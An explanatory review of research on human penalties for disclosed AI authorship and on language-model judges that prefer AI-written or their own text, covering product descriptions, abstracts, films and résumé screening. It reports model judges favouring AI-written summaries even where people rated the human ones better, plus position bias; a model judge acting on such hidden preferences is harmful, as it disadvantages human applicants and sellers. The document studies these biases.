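# Human penalties for disclosed AI work and model preferences for AI-made work

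## How a label effect differs from a preference for the text

People tend to rate a poem, story or essay lower when they learn that AI wrote it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often choose an AI text over a human one when neither author is named. These two tendencies increasingly affect the same decisions. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, point out that people now use models on both sides of decisions such as hiring, where applicants write with them and employers screen with them. Often a person reads the same application as well. A process in which people and models judge the same work is a mixed pipeline, and the applicant's result can depend on which tendency is stronger.

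Disclosing AI use lowered people's ratings of creative writing by an average of 6.2% across sixteen experiments, according to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) compared how models and people chose between products when GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had written one description and a person had written the other. Models picked the product with GPT-4's description 89% of the time, and people picked it 36% of the time.

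Both results can be true because the researchers changed different things. In the sixteen experiments, they kept the text the same and changed who readers believed had written it. Laurito and colleagues changed the text itself and named no author.

### The text effect and the disclosure penalty

Two quantities keep the experiments apart. The text effect, t, is how much better or worse a judge rates AI-written work than comparable human-written work when nobody names an author. It is positive when the AI work comes out ahead. The disclosure penalty, p, is how far the judge's rating of one and the same work falls when the judge learns that AI made it or helped to make it. The net effect depends on what the judge knows:

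- if the judge knows that AI made the work, net effect = t − p
- if the judge does not know, net effect = t

In an invented example, a judge reads two essays with no names on them and gives the AI essay 7.0 and the human essay 6.6, so t is +0.4. The judge then learns which essay came from AI and takes 0.6 off its score, so p is 0.6. The AI essay ends up with 6.4, and the net effect is −0.2. Using the same judge's scores, a researcher who looked only at the blind marks would report a preference for AI writing, while one who looked only at the deduction would report a bias against it.

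The judge in the example could be a person or a model, since either can have a preference for the text (t) and a reaction to the label (p). In *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (2023), people rated AI messages as good as or better than human ones when the source was hidden, but slightly preferred human messages when they knew the source. Haverals and Martin (2026) found in *The Human-Authorship Halo* that models react to labels too. The summary "people dislike AI work and models like it" is therefore at best premature, because it compares people's p with models' t.

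### Changing the label and changing the text

Measuring p requires keeping the text the same. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, call this a pure attribution design. Their participants each read one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some saw a line above the story naming J. Taylor, a fiction writer, as the author, some saw a line naming Claude, an AI system, and the rest saw no author line. Because assignment was random, a difference in average ratings beyond chance has to come from the line. This design does not measure how good AI writing is. Manav Raj, who ran the sixteen experiments with Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, made that point to Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*.

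The penalty p measures how an AI label changes ratings compared with no label. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) tested this. People rated AI-generated essays and stories with and without a notice of ChatGPT's part in them, and the notice lowered the ratings. Raj and his colleagues, at least in their first group of experiments, compared an AI label with a human label, so the difference they measured includes both the penalty and any credit that readers give for a human label.

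The choice of baseline can change whether an AI label appears to lower or raise ratings. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, stories averaged 4.52 on a seven-point scale with an AI label, 4.72 with a human label and 4.37 with no label. The AI-labeled stories therefore scored 0.20 points lower than the human-labeled ones but 0.15 points higher than the unlabeled ones. Neither difference is statistically reliable with 254 readers, so the results illustrate the baseline problem but are not evidence that AI labels help. Readers who saw no label estimated that the story took about 75 minutes to write, compared with 148 minutes for those who saw the human label and 6 for those who saw the AI label. This suggests that many readers without a label assumed a human author.

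Measuring t requires comparing two unlabeled texts that differ as little as possible except in who wrote them. Laurito and colleagues used 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced each human description to a list of features, and the models then wrote new descriptions from the list. For the papers, the researchers had to ask for abstracts about as long as the human ones, because the models otherwise wrote two to three times as much.

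Even with such care, t combines any advantage the AI text has in quality with any taste the judge has for it that is unrelated to quality. Laurito and colleagues tried to separate these by showing the pairs to people, also blind, and counting as bias only the amount by which models favoured AI text more than people did. This is a reasonable first step, but the baseline is small (13 research assistants), and it treats human taste as the measure of quality. In *AI AI Bias*, an early version of the work, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) granted that the models might simply be "superhuman" shoppers, but thought bias more likely.

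### Blind, open and swapped labels

An experiment can vary both the text and the label. Haverals and Martin took thirty passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in ninety-nine styles, and used GPT-4 to write another version of each. Judges then picked the passage that better matched the style. They saw only "A" and "B" with blind labels, the true authors with open labels, and the two authors' names exchanged with swapped labels.

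The invented essays show what each condition isolates. Suppose the judge subtracts 0.6 from the score of any essay with an AI label and leaves the score unchanged for a human label.

| Labels | AI essay | Human essay | Lead of the AI essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 7.0 | 6.6 | +0.4 |
| Open | 6.4 | 6.6 | −0.2 |
| Swapped | 7.0 | 6.0 | +1.0 |

The blind lead is t. The open lead is t − p, which is what a judge who knows the truth would act on, but we can't tell from it alone how much comes from the text and how much from the label. The swapped lead is t + p. Half the difference between the swapped and open leads is p (half of 1.2 is 0.6), and their midpoint is t again.

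If the judge also adds a bonus for a human label, half the distance equals p, the penalty for an AI label, plus that bonus. Comparing blind judgments with open ones also gives the sum, since the open judgments show both labels at once. Only ratings of a single text, with and without the AI label, measure p alone.

Real judges can come close to this simple arithmetic. The 556 people in Haverals and Martin's experiment chose the GPT-4 passage 55.3% of the time blind, 47.8% with open labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. The midpoint of the last two figures is 54.7%, almost the blind rate. Haverals and Martin call the whole 13.7-point gap between them attribution bias, so roughly half of it is comparable to p. Some of the gap may also be respect for Queneau. The bias persisted when the researchers repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they did so only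 with models. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) combines blind and swapped labels in a similar way with human raters.

### How a language model acts as a judge

A model judge is a language model used to score, rank or choose between pieces of work. The user writes an instruction, pastes in the work and reads the reply. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual formats, including single-answer grading, in which the model scores one text, and pairwise comparison, in which it picks the better of two texts or declares a tie. Scoring takes fewer judgments when there are many texts, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of texts. But scores can fail to reflect small differences, and they change more than pairwise verdicts do when the user switches to another model.

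Laurito and colleagues presented the product descriptions and asked, "what do you recommend choosing?" For papers, they asked which of the two belonged in a literature review. They did not ask which description was better written, so an AI–human difference in the answers means that the prose affected the choice of the thing described. Making that choice is closer to what a shopping assistant or a screening tool does than judging the prose is.

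In pairwise judging, the order of the options can decide the answer. When Zheng and colleagues showed models two very similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, only 24%. Newer models vary widely. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that the win rate of the option in one fixed position differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 19.2 for the small open model Qwen 3 8B. Recent commercial models can still have this bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) lists 908 order-biased comparisons by Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 794 of them the model chose whichever option came second in both orders.

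If the AI text always came first, a bias toward the first option would look the same as a preference for AI writing. So researchers show each pair twice, with the order swapped. Zheng and colleagues count a win only when a text wins in both orders, while Laurito and colleagues average the results from both orders.

Averaging over both orders removes the false preference, but it also dilutes a real one. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that takes the first option 80% of the time regardless of content and chooses the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases. Its overall rate for AI text is 58% (half of 80, plus 90% of 20), although its preference is 90% when order does not interfere. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reexamined the records of this experiment and found that position alone decided about 40% of the items in the typical run with order data.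 The published choice rates for models with a strong order habit therefore probably understate their preference for AI text.

### AI–AI bias and self-preference

A positive t in a model judge could reflect either AI–AI bias or self-preference. AI–AI bias is the tendency of model judges to choose options described by a language model over the same options described by a person. Self-preference is the narrower tendency of a model to favour text that it wrote itself. Under pure self-preference, a job applicant would gain by guessing which model the employer uses, but if models share the same preferences, text from almost any model would help.

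Zheng and colleagues found hints of self-preference in 2023 but could not determine whether it was real. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher, but both also favoured some other models.

Żatuchin's reanalysis is a more direct test. In Laurito and colleagues' experiment the same five models wrote the descriptions and judged them, which gives a five-by-five grid of choice rates for each type of item. Żatuchin models each cell as a sum:

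share choosing the AI text = average + writer effect + judge effect + γ (only where writer and judge are the same model) + noise

The writer effect accounts for text that appeals to every judge, and the judge effect accounts for a general preference for AI text, so γ measures the self-preference that remains. Pooled over products, papers and films, γ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The design had a 97% chance of detecting a self-preference of 5 points, so a large one is unlikely, though the test could have missed a small one. But all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time.

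That is decent evidence that these five models, none released after 2024, share a preference. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and he discloses that the question bears on his business, though the underlying counts are public. He cites other experiments in which judges favoured models of their own family by 3 to 12 points. His data include only one pair of a judge and a model from the same family, which is too few to confirm or rule out that effect.

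Familiarity may explain why the two biases are so hard to tell apart. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found that model judges, more than human ones, give higher marks to text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. They did so whether or not they had written the text. A model's own prose is predictable to it, and much of what other models write presumably is too.

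Models can also favor work because it is labeled as their own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed prose style as a factor by asking ten recent models to pick twenty story ingredients from a fixed list and then rate their own and one another's picks. Seven of the ten rated their own picks higher on average. This advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the picks and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. But labeling a selection "your own selection" rather than "another language model" raised its score, regardless of who had made it.

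### Where the disagreement lies

There are three competing views of how t and p combine. On the first, people will keep AI-made work at a disadvantage, because their penalty has been so persistent. On the second, model judges will give AI-made work the advantage, because their text effect is positive and they are doing more of the judging. On the third, models also have a disclosure penalty, so they mark work down once they learn that AI made it. These views differ on whether the judge who decides will know that AI made the work, and whether that knowledge will lower its rating by more than the text raised it.

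## The case that people will keep AI-made work at a disadvantage

The case depends on p, the disclosure penalty. If readers mark a work down whenever they learn that AI made it, and nobody can prevent this, then better models help only to a limited extent, because they raise t, the text effect, without changing p. People also remain the final audience for a lot of work. A novel needs human readers even if a model selected it from the submissions, and a manager usually still decides who gets a bonus. On this view, AI-made work is at a disadvantage in every such decision, provided that the person knows AI made it.

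### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) provides the best evidence for a consistent penalty. It reports sixteen experiments on 27,491 people, run between March 2023 and June 2024. The researchers preregistered all of them, filing their plans before collecting the data, so they had less room to pick out flattering results afterwards.

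Each participant read a short piece, in most experiments a poem or story by ChatGPT. Some, chosen at random, read that an AI model had written it, and others read that a person had. That person was "a poet" in the first experiment and usually "a participant in a prior study" in the later ones. Participants then rated the piece's quality, its creativity and their enjoyment of it from 1 to 7 or, in most of the later experiments, rated its overall appeal.

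As already mentioned, the AI label lowered ratings by 6.2%. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary of the research for publishers, gives the pooled difference as a Cohen's d of 0.24, about a quarter of the typical spread in ratings among readers. It also reports a statistically significant drop in 14 of the 16 experiments, so the effect is dependable but small. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader who saw the AI label would, about 57% of the time, rate a piece lower than a random reader who saw the human label. With no penalty, the figure would be 50%.

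The last experiment used five stories that had won a Writer's Digest competition between 2018 and 2022, presumably without help from AI. The AI label still lowered their appeal by 0.39 points. This suggests that the penalty may persist even if AI writing becomes good enough to win prizes.

Dolan notes that the participants came from an online platform whose users tend to be fairly comfortable with technology. They also read only creative writing. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) helps with both limits. It reports an early 2025 survey of nationally representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people, who rated three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Respondents rated the same slogans lower when they were credited to "AI-powered marketing software" than to a marketing professional. Some of that gap may reflect respect for professionals,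 which is less likely to affect the ratings when the human author is an anonymous participant in an earlier experiment.

### Attempts to remove the penalty

In most of the sixteen experiments, Raj and his colleagues also tried to change the size of the penalty. They first varied the content of the writing, then how readers approached it, and finally the description of the AI's role.

| What the researchers varied | What happened to the penalty |
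|---|---|
| Poems or prose, on neutral, happy or sad subjects | No consistent change |
| First-person or third-person narration | Larger for enjoyment of first-person poems, with only a weak sign of this in prose |
| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | Smaller for aliens in one experiment but not in the next |
| Instructions to judge artistry or objective quality | No detectable change |
| An article beforehand about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities | No detectable change |
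| A name, a gender and a human-like description for the AI | Larger in one experiment, no detectable change in four others |
| Credit to a person who used AI, instead of to AI alone | About the same size |

With this many comparisons, a few will show apparent effects by chance, so it was worth repeating the tests. Two early results did not replicate. In the first experiment with alien stories, the AI label lowered the creativity rating of a story about humans by 0.40 points and that of a story about aliens by only 0.13, which might have meant that readers mind AI authorship less when no person has lived through the subject. A similar experiment with 3,510 readers found no such advantage for alien stories. Giving the AI a human name and backstory also seemed at first to make readers harsher, but it made no detectable difference in two follow-up experiments.

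The researchers also tested whether the AI label gives readers mixed feelings rather than a lower opinion. They asked people to rate the good and bad qualities of a piece separately, and found that readers liked the labeled piece less but were no more ambivalent about it.

The sixteen experiments found nothing that reliably reduced the penalty. This makes a complete and easy cure look unlikely, but a partial one could have gone unnoticed, because it takes far more readers to show that a penalty has shrunk than to show that it exists. In the experiment that compared first-person with third-person prose, which had 2,753 readers, the AI label lowered the creativity rating of third-person stories by 0.20 points. First-person narration changed the label's effect by an estimated −0.02 points, with a standard error of 0.10 and a 95% interval from roughly −0.23 to +0.18. That range includes changes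 large enough to remove most of the penalty or to double it.

### Why readers mark the work down

Raj and his colleagues think that readers mark AI writing down because it seems less authentic to them. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of the label into a part that runs through some other judgment and a part that does not:

total effect = (effect of the label on authenticity × link between authenticity and rating) + direct effect

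In the prose experiment above, the AI label lowered the perceived authenticity of third-person stories by 0.440 points, and each point of authenticity went with 0.518 points of creativity. Multiplying the two gives an effect through authenticity of −0.228. Once the researchers adjusted for authenticity, the label had no detectable effect of its own (+0.024). Together, the two effects make up the penalty of 0.20. *The authenticity penalty* reports similar figures for the eight experiments that measured authenticity, with −0.292 of the total effect of −0.327 running through authenticity.

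This suggests that authenticity causes the penalty but does not show it. The researchers randomly assigned the labels but not readers' feelings of authenticity, so a reader who has already decided that a story is mediocre may call it inauthentic for that reason. "Authentic" may also mean little more here than "a person wrote this", in which case the explanation is close to a restatement of the finding. Other judgments could also explain the penalty. In the prose experiment, the AI label lowered perceived effort by 1.23 points, much more than it lowered authenticity. After adjusting for effort, the researchers found that AI-labeled third-person stories scored 0.36 points *higher* on creativity than human-labeled ones. The researchers favour authenticity mainly because it accounted for the penalty in every experiment where they measured it.

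If they are right, the penalty depends little on how capable people think AI is. That would fit the finding that articles about AI's abilities changed what readers thought AI could do but did not make them judge its stories more favorably. It would also strengthen the case for a lasting disadvantage, because models would not become more human as they became more capable.

### The penalty on the person

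People can also think less of a creator without thinking less of the work. In *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation*, McGuire summarises three experiments and a field survey that compared people who had created something with an AI and people who had done so with another person. The work included chair designs, startup pitches and advertisements, and the judges included managers and investors as well as laypeople. McGuire and his colleagues found no reliable difference in how judges rated the work. But the judges thought the people who had worked with AI had put in less effort, and therefore trusted them less and saw them as less competent and less warm.

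That seems to conflict with the sixteen experiments, in which the work itself was rated lower. But McGuire's creators had a partner in both conditions, while the human authors in most of Raj's comparisons worked alone. The kinds of work also differed, and people may care more about who wrote a poem than about who made a chair.

A good reputation does not seem to protect creators from the penalty for disclosing AI use. FIU News' *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* describes an experiment in which participants all heard the same short piece of video game music. Some believed the film composer Hans Zimmer had written it, and others believed a first-year music student had. Hearing that the composer had collaborated with AI hurt Zimmer's reputation too.

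*The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 experiments, with 3,846 participants, that measured how much less people pay workers who use AI. In the first, participants imagined running a small business that usually paid graphic designers $40 to $60 for about an hour's work. A new designer estimated that an advertisement would take an hour. Participants offered $47 on average when AI wasn't mentioned and $33 when the designer had asked to use it, even though the time estimate was the same.

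Kim and colleagues also ran two experiments with real bonuses instead of hypothetical offers. They had 60 gig workers write social media posts about a fictional coffee maker, some using ChatGPT, and picked four posts of similar length and quality. They labeled two of the four workers as AI users at random. When 140 other participants divided a $1 bonus among the four, the two workers labeled as AI users received 35 cents between them and the other two received 65 cents. In the second experiment, 505 participants each saw one post and could award up to $5. Those who read that the worker had used AI chose $2.28 on average, compared with $3.27 for those who read nothing about AI.

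That is a 30% cut, about the same as in the imaginary design job and much larger than the 6.2% drop in ratings of creative writing. The percentages are not strictly comparable, since a bonus, unlike a rating, can fall to zero. Still, the penalty seems to be larger for the person than for the work.

Kim and colleagues found that people did not penalize help in general. Participants offered $54 to a designer who worked with another designer, $49 to one who worked alone, and $35 to one who used AI. The lower pay for AI users came partly from a belief that they deserve less credit, and this part of the cut was smaller when the bonus was written into the worker's contract. It is debatable whether all of this is bias, since a worker who had AI do part of the job arguably did earn less of the credit. Because the labels were random, differences in the posts can't explain the cut, but the belief about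 credit could still be reasonable.

Trust and perceived competence also fall. Nikolova's respondents had less confidence in the AI software than in the marketing professional to write a good slogan. Nikolova and colleagues also cite Schilke and Reimann (2025) for evidence that disclosing AI use erodes trust in the source. Kim and colleagues cite research in which people who used AI at work expected others to doubt their competence and motivation, and were right.

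As defined earlier, p concerns only the rating of the work, so it includes none of this. But an employer reading a cover letter uses the letter to judge the applicant, so in hiring the penalty on the work and the penalty on the person could easily add up.

### How much of the work AI did

Some older evidence suggests that people penalize work more when AI contributed more to it. The raters in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) were harsher when ChatGPT had generated the text than when it had edited a person's draft. Disclosing the editing made little difference to ratings of argumentative essays and slightly lowered those of stories. Kim and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people thought a worker should take less credit for a campaign proposal if the worker had relied on AI more.

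Raj and his colleagues found no such gradient. They gave some readers of the prize-winning stories a third label, which credited a participant who had used an AI model. That label lowered appeal by 0.390 points, compared with 0.393 for the label that credited AI alone. An earlier experiment with ChatGPT's stories found the same pattern.

The wording of the disclosure may explain the disagreement. A reader who learns that AI edited a draft knows that a person wrote it, while "using an AI model" could mean anything from fixing commas to typing a one-sentence prompt and accepting the result. Readers may assume that AI wrote the whole piece. None of these experiments tested this directly, but if it is true, readers will penalize a writer who vaguely discloses a little AI help as much as one who had AI write everything.

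### When nobody names the author

The main objection to this view is that p is only one of the two parts of the net effect, and the sixteen experiments did not measure the other, t. People often like unlabeled AI text at least as much as human text, as they did in *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (2023). In Haverals and Martin's experiment, true labels turned GPT-4's narrow lead in blind comparisons into a narrow deficit, but the drop was only 7.5 points. With the same drop, a model whose passages won 60% of blind comparisons would still win 52.5% when readers knew who wrote each passage.

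The penalty for disclosed AI work is decisive only while people's blind preference for AI writing, meaning their preference when they don't know its source, is weak. That preference is weak or negative in some tasks, as with Laurito and colleagues' product descriptions, but could already be large in others. The prize-winning stories indicate that good writing does not remove the penalty, but people will still favor AI work if it is good enough for their blind preference to exceed the penalty.

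Lower ratings may not change what people do. Nikolova and colleagues describe an experiment by Abel and Johnson (2025) in which 654 Americans read the same GPT-4 story, attributed to either ChatGPT or a human author. Readers who saw ChatGPT's name thought the story less authentic and less creative, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay as much to read the ending. In one experiment by Raj and colleagues, readers could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece. The AI label made no detectable difference to that choice, but it was also unclear whether the label lowered ratings in that experiment.

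Kim's experiments point the other way, and the bonuses in them were real money. Nikolova and colleagues also invited respondents to write their own slogan, and those who had seen the AI label were 3.4 percentage points less likely to do so, a relative drop of 13% that came mainly from the Dutch sample. Perhaps people are more willing to cut someone else's pay than to miss the end of a story. If so, the penalty matters most when people judge work for an employer or institution, and least when they choose something to enjoy.

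### Dislike of AI or favour toward people

Another objection is that readers may have nothing against AI and simply give extra credit to people, which would produce the same gap in Raj's experiments. The distinction doesn't affect the ranking when both works carry true labels, but it matters when only one work has a label. If readers dislike AI, labelling AI work hurts it. If they only favour people, AI work does no worse with a label than without one, and human work benefits from proof that a person did it.

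The pay experiments suggest that people penalise AI use and don't only favour human work. In most of them, Kim and colleagues gave the comparison group no information about AI use, and participants still paid the AI user less. The music experiment had the same design. Raj's human label, "a participant in a prior study", was also unlikely to attract much favour.

But people who see no label often assume a human author, as many of Todasco and Cesare's readers seemed to, so the unlabeled designer may already be getting the credit that people give to human work. That assumption was reasonable in 2023, but it becomes less so as more text comes from AI, which makes it harder to tell whether the penalty is shrinking.

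### Whether the penalty is shrinking

The earliest results suggested that the penalty was narrow and might fade. In *Art-ificial Intelligence*, a March 2023 working paper, Raj, Berg and Seamans reported that an AI label made no meaningful difference to ratings of short stories about subjects such as the moon landing, but lowered ratings of poems, mainly those in the first person. They suggested that people might object only when AI imitates human experience. They also found a smaller penalty on first-person poems among readers who knew AI tools well, and thought it might shrink as other people became familiar with the tools.

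Later evidence gave neither idea much support. Later in the project, the same researchers found a penalty on prose in both the first and the third person. They suggest that the stories may have differed, the newer model may have written better ones, or the novelty of ChatGPT may have worn off. Across the sixteen experiments, familiarity with AI tools made no consistent difference to the penalty, and *The authenticity penalty* reports that its size stayed stable over the fifteen months. McGuire finds that people with high AI literacy, such as AI developers, judge creators who use AI less harshly. However, this finding is about the creator rather than the work, and people who build AI for a living may have liked it to begin with.

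The Dutch and American surveys extend the evidence to April 2025. In work published in 2026, people still favoured texts labelled as human-written, at least in the Queneau experiment, but that work uses different texts and questions. None of it repeats an earlier experiment on new readers, so it doesn't measure a trend. Raj and his colleagues leave open whether the penalty will "persist, diminish or reverse", as Michigan Ross puts it.

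A repeat would need some care, because p can shrink without anyone warming to AI. Suppose that readers who are sure AI wrote a story rate it g points lower than readers who are sure a person did, and that a share q of the readers who see no label assume it came from AI. The average rating without a label is then already q × g points below the fully human one, and adding an AI label takes off only the rest:

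p = (1 − q) × g

Let g be 0.33, close to the pooled gap in Raj's experiments. The penalty for disclosing AI use, p, is then 0.30 if one in ten readers of unlabeled work suspects AI, and 0.13 if six in ten do. The penalty falls by more than half even though readers dislike AI writing as much as before, because more of them now also mark down unlabeled work, including work by people who never used a chatbot.

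A convincing test would therefore give the same texts to similar groups of readers in different years, with an AI label, a human label or no label. If the penalty had really declined, the gap between the AI and human labels would shrink because ratings of the AI-labeled work had risen. If individual ratings vary about as much as they did in Raj's experiments, researchers would need roughly 4,500 readers in each of two years, not counting those who see no label, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the gap had halved.

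## The case that model judges will give AI-made work the advantage

This case depends on t, the text effect. The disclosure penalty applies only when people know or suspect that AI made the work, so people who use AI can often avoid it by not saying so. A model judge's preference for AI text doesn't depend on a label, because the model responds to the writing itself. So the advantage grows as employers, shops and journals let models make more of their decisions.

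A rough calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose models make a share m of the choices between an AI text and a human one. If models choose the AI text with probability a, and people choose it with probability h, then:

AI text's share of all choices = m × a + (1 − m) × h

Laurito and colleagues found that models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time and people chose them 36% of the time. At those rates, the AI descriptions would be chosen more than half the time if models made just over a quarter of the choices.

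### Choosing a product by its description

Laurito and colleagues borrowed their design from research on job discrimination. In a 2007 experiment, Carlsson and Rooth sent Swedish employers identical job applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names. Laurito and colleagues used the prose itself, instead of a name, to signal whether a human or a model had written a text. Hundreds of people wrote the human texts, including sellers on an e-commerce site, scientists and Wikipedia contributors, and five models wrote the competing versions.

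The models wrote product descriptions from a list of features, and abstracts from the full paper with its abstract removed. For films, they received only the title and year and had to supply the plot from memory. The two film summaries could therefore differ in content as well as style, which makes the film test less controlled than the others.

GPT-4's preference for its own product descriptions evidently did not come from being told to sell the product. In the 2024 version of their work, Laurito and colleagues compared two prompts for product descriptions. One supplied the product's title and asked for an attractive advertisement, while the other left out the title and asked for an ordinary listing. GPT-4 chose its own description over the human one 88% of the time with the first prompt and 87% with the second.

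The researchers then asked the judge to choose a product, telling it that a client wanted a decision and that it had to pick one even if the products were more or less identical. Both descriptions were of the same product, so a model that ignored the writing would have had no reason to favour either. The judge answered in its own words, and a second query extracted its choice or recorded that it hadn't made a clear one. The researchers left unclear answers out of the percentages.

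### The comparison with people

Laurito and colleagues count as bias only the amount by which models chose AI text more often than their research assistants, who could also say they had no preference. They reason that if AI prose contains real signs that a product or paper is good, people should respond to those signs too. The assistants' preference for AI text is therefore a rough upper limit on how much of the models' preference could be due to quality. The comparison also removes any appeal unrelated to quality that AI writing has for both people and models.

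The published version gives these rates of choosing the item with the AI text:

| Item and AI writer | People | Models | Excess among models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 points |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 points |
| Abstracts, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 points |
| Abstracts, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 points |
| Films, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 points |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 point |

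In the 2024 version of their paper, Laurito and colleagues claimed discrimination only for products. GPT-4 chose GPT-4's product descriptions 87–88% of the time, while the human assistants chose them 28% of the time. For paper abstracts, GPT-4 chose the AI version 77% of the time and the assistants 60%, a result they called inconclusive. Since people also preferred the AI abstracts, the models may have written better ones. It can also be reasonable to judge a paper by the style of its abstract, which is a sample of the paper's writing, whereas the style of an advertisement reveals much less about the product. In the published version, Laurito and colleagues no longer call the abstract result inconclusive and treat the gap between models and people as evidence of bias.

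The 2024 data seem to support the earlier caution. The human assistants chose GPT-4's abstract 167 times and the human-written one 88 times, and had no preference 24 times. The 60% figure includes those 24 answers in the total, but the researchers excluded the models' unclear answers. Excluding both raises the human figure to about 65% and shrinks the gap from 17 points to about 12. In the product result, the same change raises the human figure only from 28% to 30%.

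Only six assistants judged each type of item. None were real shoppers, and most weren't looking for papers to cite. The product gap is so large that a better sample probably wouldn't remove it, but a gap of 12 points could easily disappear.

### Order effects and model size

Several judges strongly tended to pick the first option. In the published tables, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, chose the first product 73% of the time, and GPT-4 chose the first film just as often. This tendency hides part of any preference, even when each pair is shown in both orders. In the records that Żatuchin reanalysed, Llama 3.1 chose its own product descriptions 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time when it gave the same answer in both orders. The 83% figure may overstate its general preference, because models probably choose by order when they rate the descriptions about equally. Still, correcting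 for order would strengthen the finding for this judge.

One of the film results also depends heavily on which answers were counted. Żatuchin found three runs in which GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries. It chose them 54%, 66% and 70% of the time, as its unclear answers rose from 22 to 94 to 142 out of 500. The published result uses the last run.

The 2024 tests suggest that the preference grows as models improve. This counts against another objection, that the models tested are old and the preference may be a defect of weak models. Among three sizes of Qwen 1.5, an open model from Alibaba, the smallest was close to indifferent and chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 53–56% of the time. The two larger ones chose them 82–86% of the time. Every judge also chose GPT-4's descriptions over human ones more often than it chose GPT-3.5's over human ones, so the stronger model's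 writing had a larger advantage.

However, stronger judges did not always favour AI writing more. GPT-4 chose GPT-3.5's advertisements over human ones 62% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose them 74% of the time. More capable judges may be more selective about AI text.

### Résumés with the same qualifications

Xu and colleagues studied hiring, with newer models and more human texts. They used 2,245 résumés from 24 occupations that job seekers had written before chatbots were common. Each opened with a summary, typically about 50 words long. They removed it and had each of nine models write a new one from the rest of the résumé, within the usual range of lengths. The candidate's jobs, skills and education stayed the same.

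The judge model received only two summaries of the same candidate, one written by a person and one by the model itself, in random order. Its task was to pick the one that better presented the candidate's skills and experience. This differs from the product test because a model that picks the better-written summary is following its instructions. The result is evidence of bias only if the AI summaries were no better than the human ones.

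The measure that Xu and colleagues use for bias is easy to misread. If s is the share of choices that go to the judge's own text, then:

bias = s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1

A bias of 82% therefore means the judge chose its own summary 91% of the time. On this scale, the 89% choice rate for GPT-4's product descriptions would be a bias of 78%.

Before any adjustment for quality, eight of the nine models had a bias of between 26% and 98%. The five larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, still had biases of 67% to 82% after the researchers adjusted for features such as length, tone, vocabulary and similarity to the rest of the résumé. This means they chose their own summaries about 84% to 91% of the time when the measured features were equal. The 2025 version of the paper put these biases at 68% to 88%. The range had been lowered by the February 2026 revision, which doesn't change the conclusion.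 The adjusted bias was much smaller in small models, at 28% for Mistral-7B and about 12% for Llama 3.2 3B. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest, showed no reliable preference for its own text.

Two summaries can match on all these features even though one is clearly better, so the researchers also had 18 online participants each compare 30 pairs without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even where the participants thought the human-written one was better. This is more direct evidence of bias, although only three participants judged each pairing of writers.

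The models may also have had an unfair advantage because they could pick the most impressive facts from the whole résumé. To test this, Xu and colleagues had models revise the original summary instead, with instructions to keep the candidate's experience and qualifications. The preference was weaker, but for some models it still exceeded 90%. Revising a summary is probably closer to what most applicants do with AI, and the result suggests that they can benefit without having AI write one from scratch.

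Xu and colleagues call all of this self-preference, but they always compared the human summary with the judge's own, so a general preference for AI writing would give the same result. Their comparisons between models help to separate the two explanations. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's by 28 points, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 also preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to their own, by 39 and about 7 points respectively. This agreement fits the shared taste that Żatuchin found. After the quality adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 still favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points, so some self-preference may remain. An applicant would gain a lot by using any good model and perhaps a little more by correctly guessing which one the employer uses.

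### From preferences to shortlists

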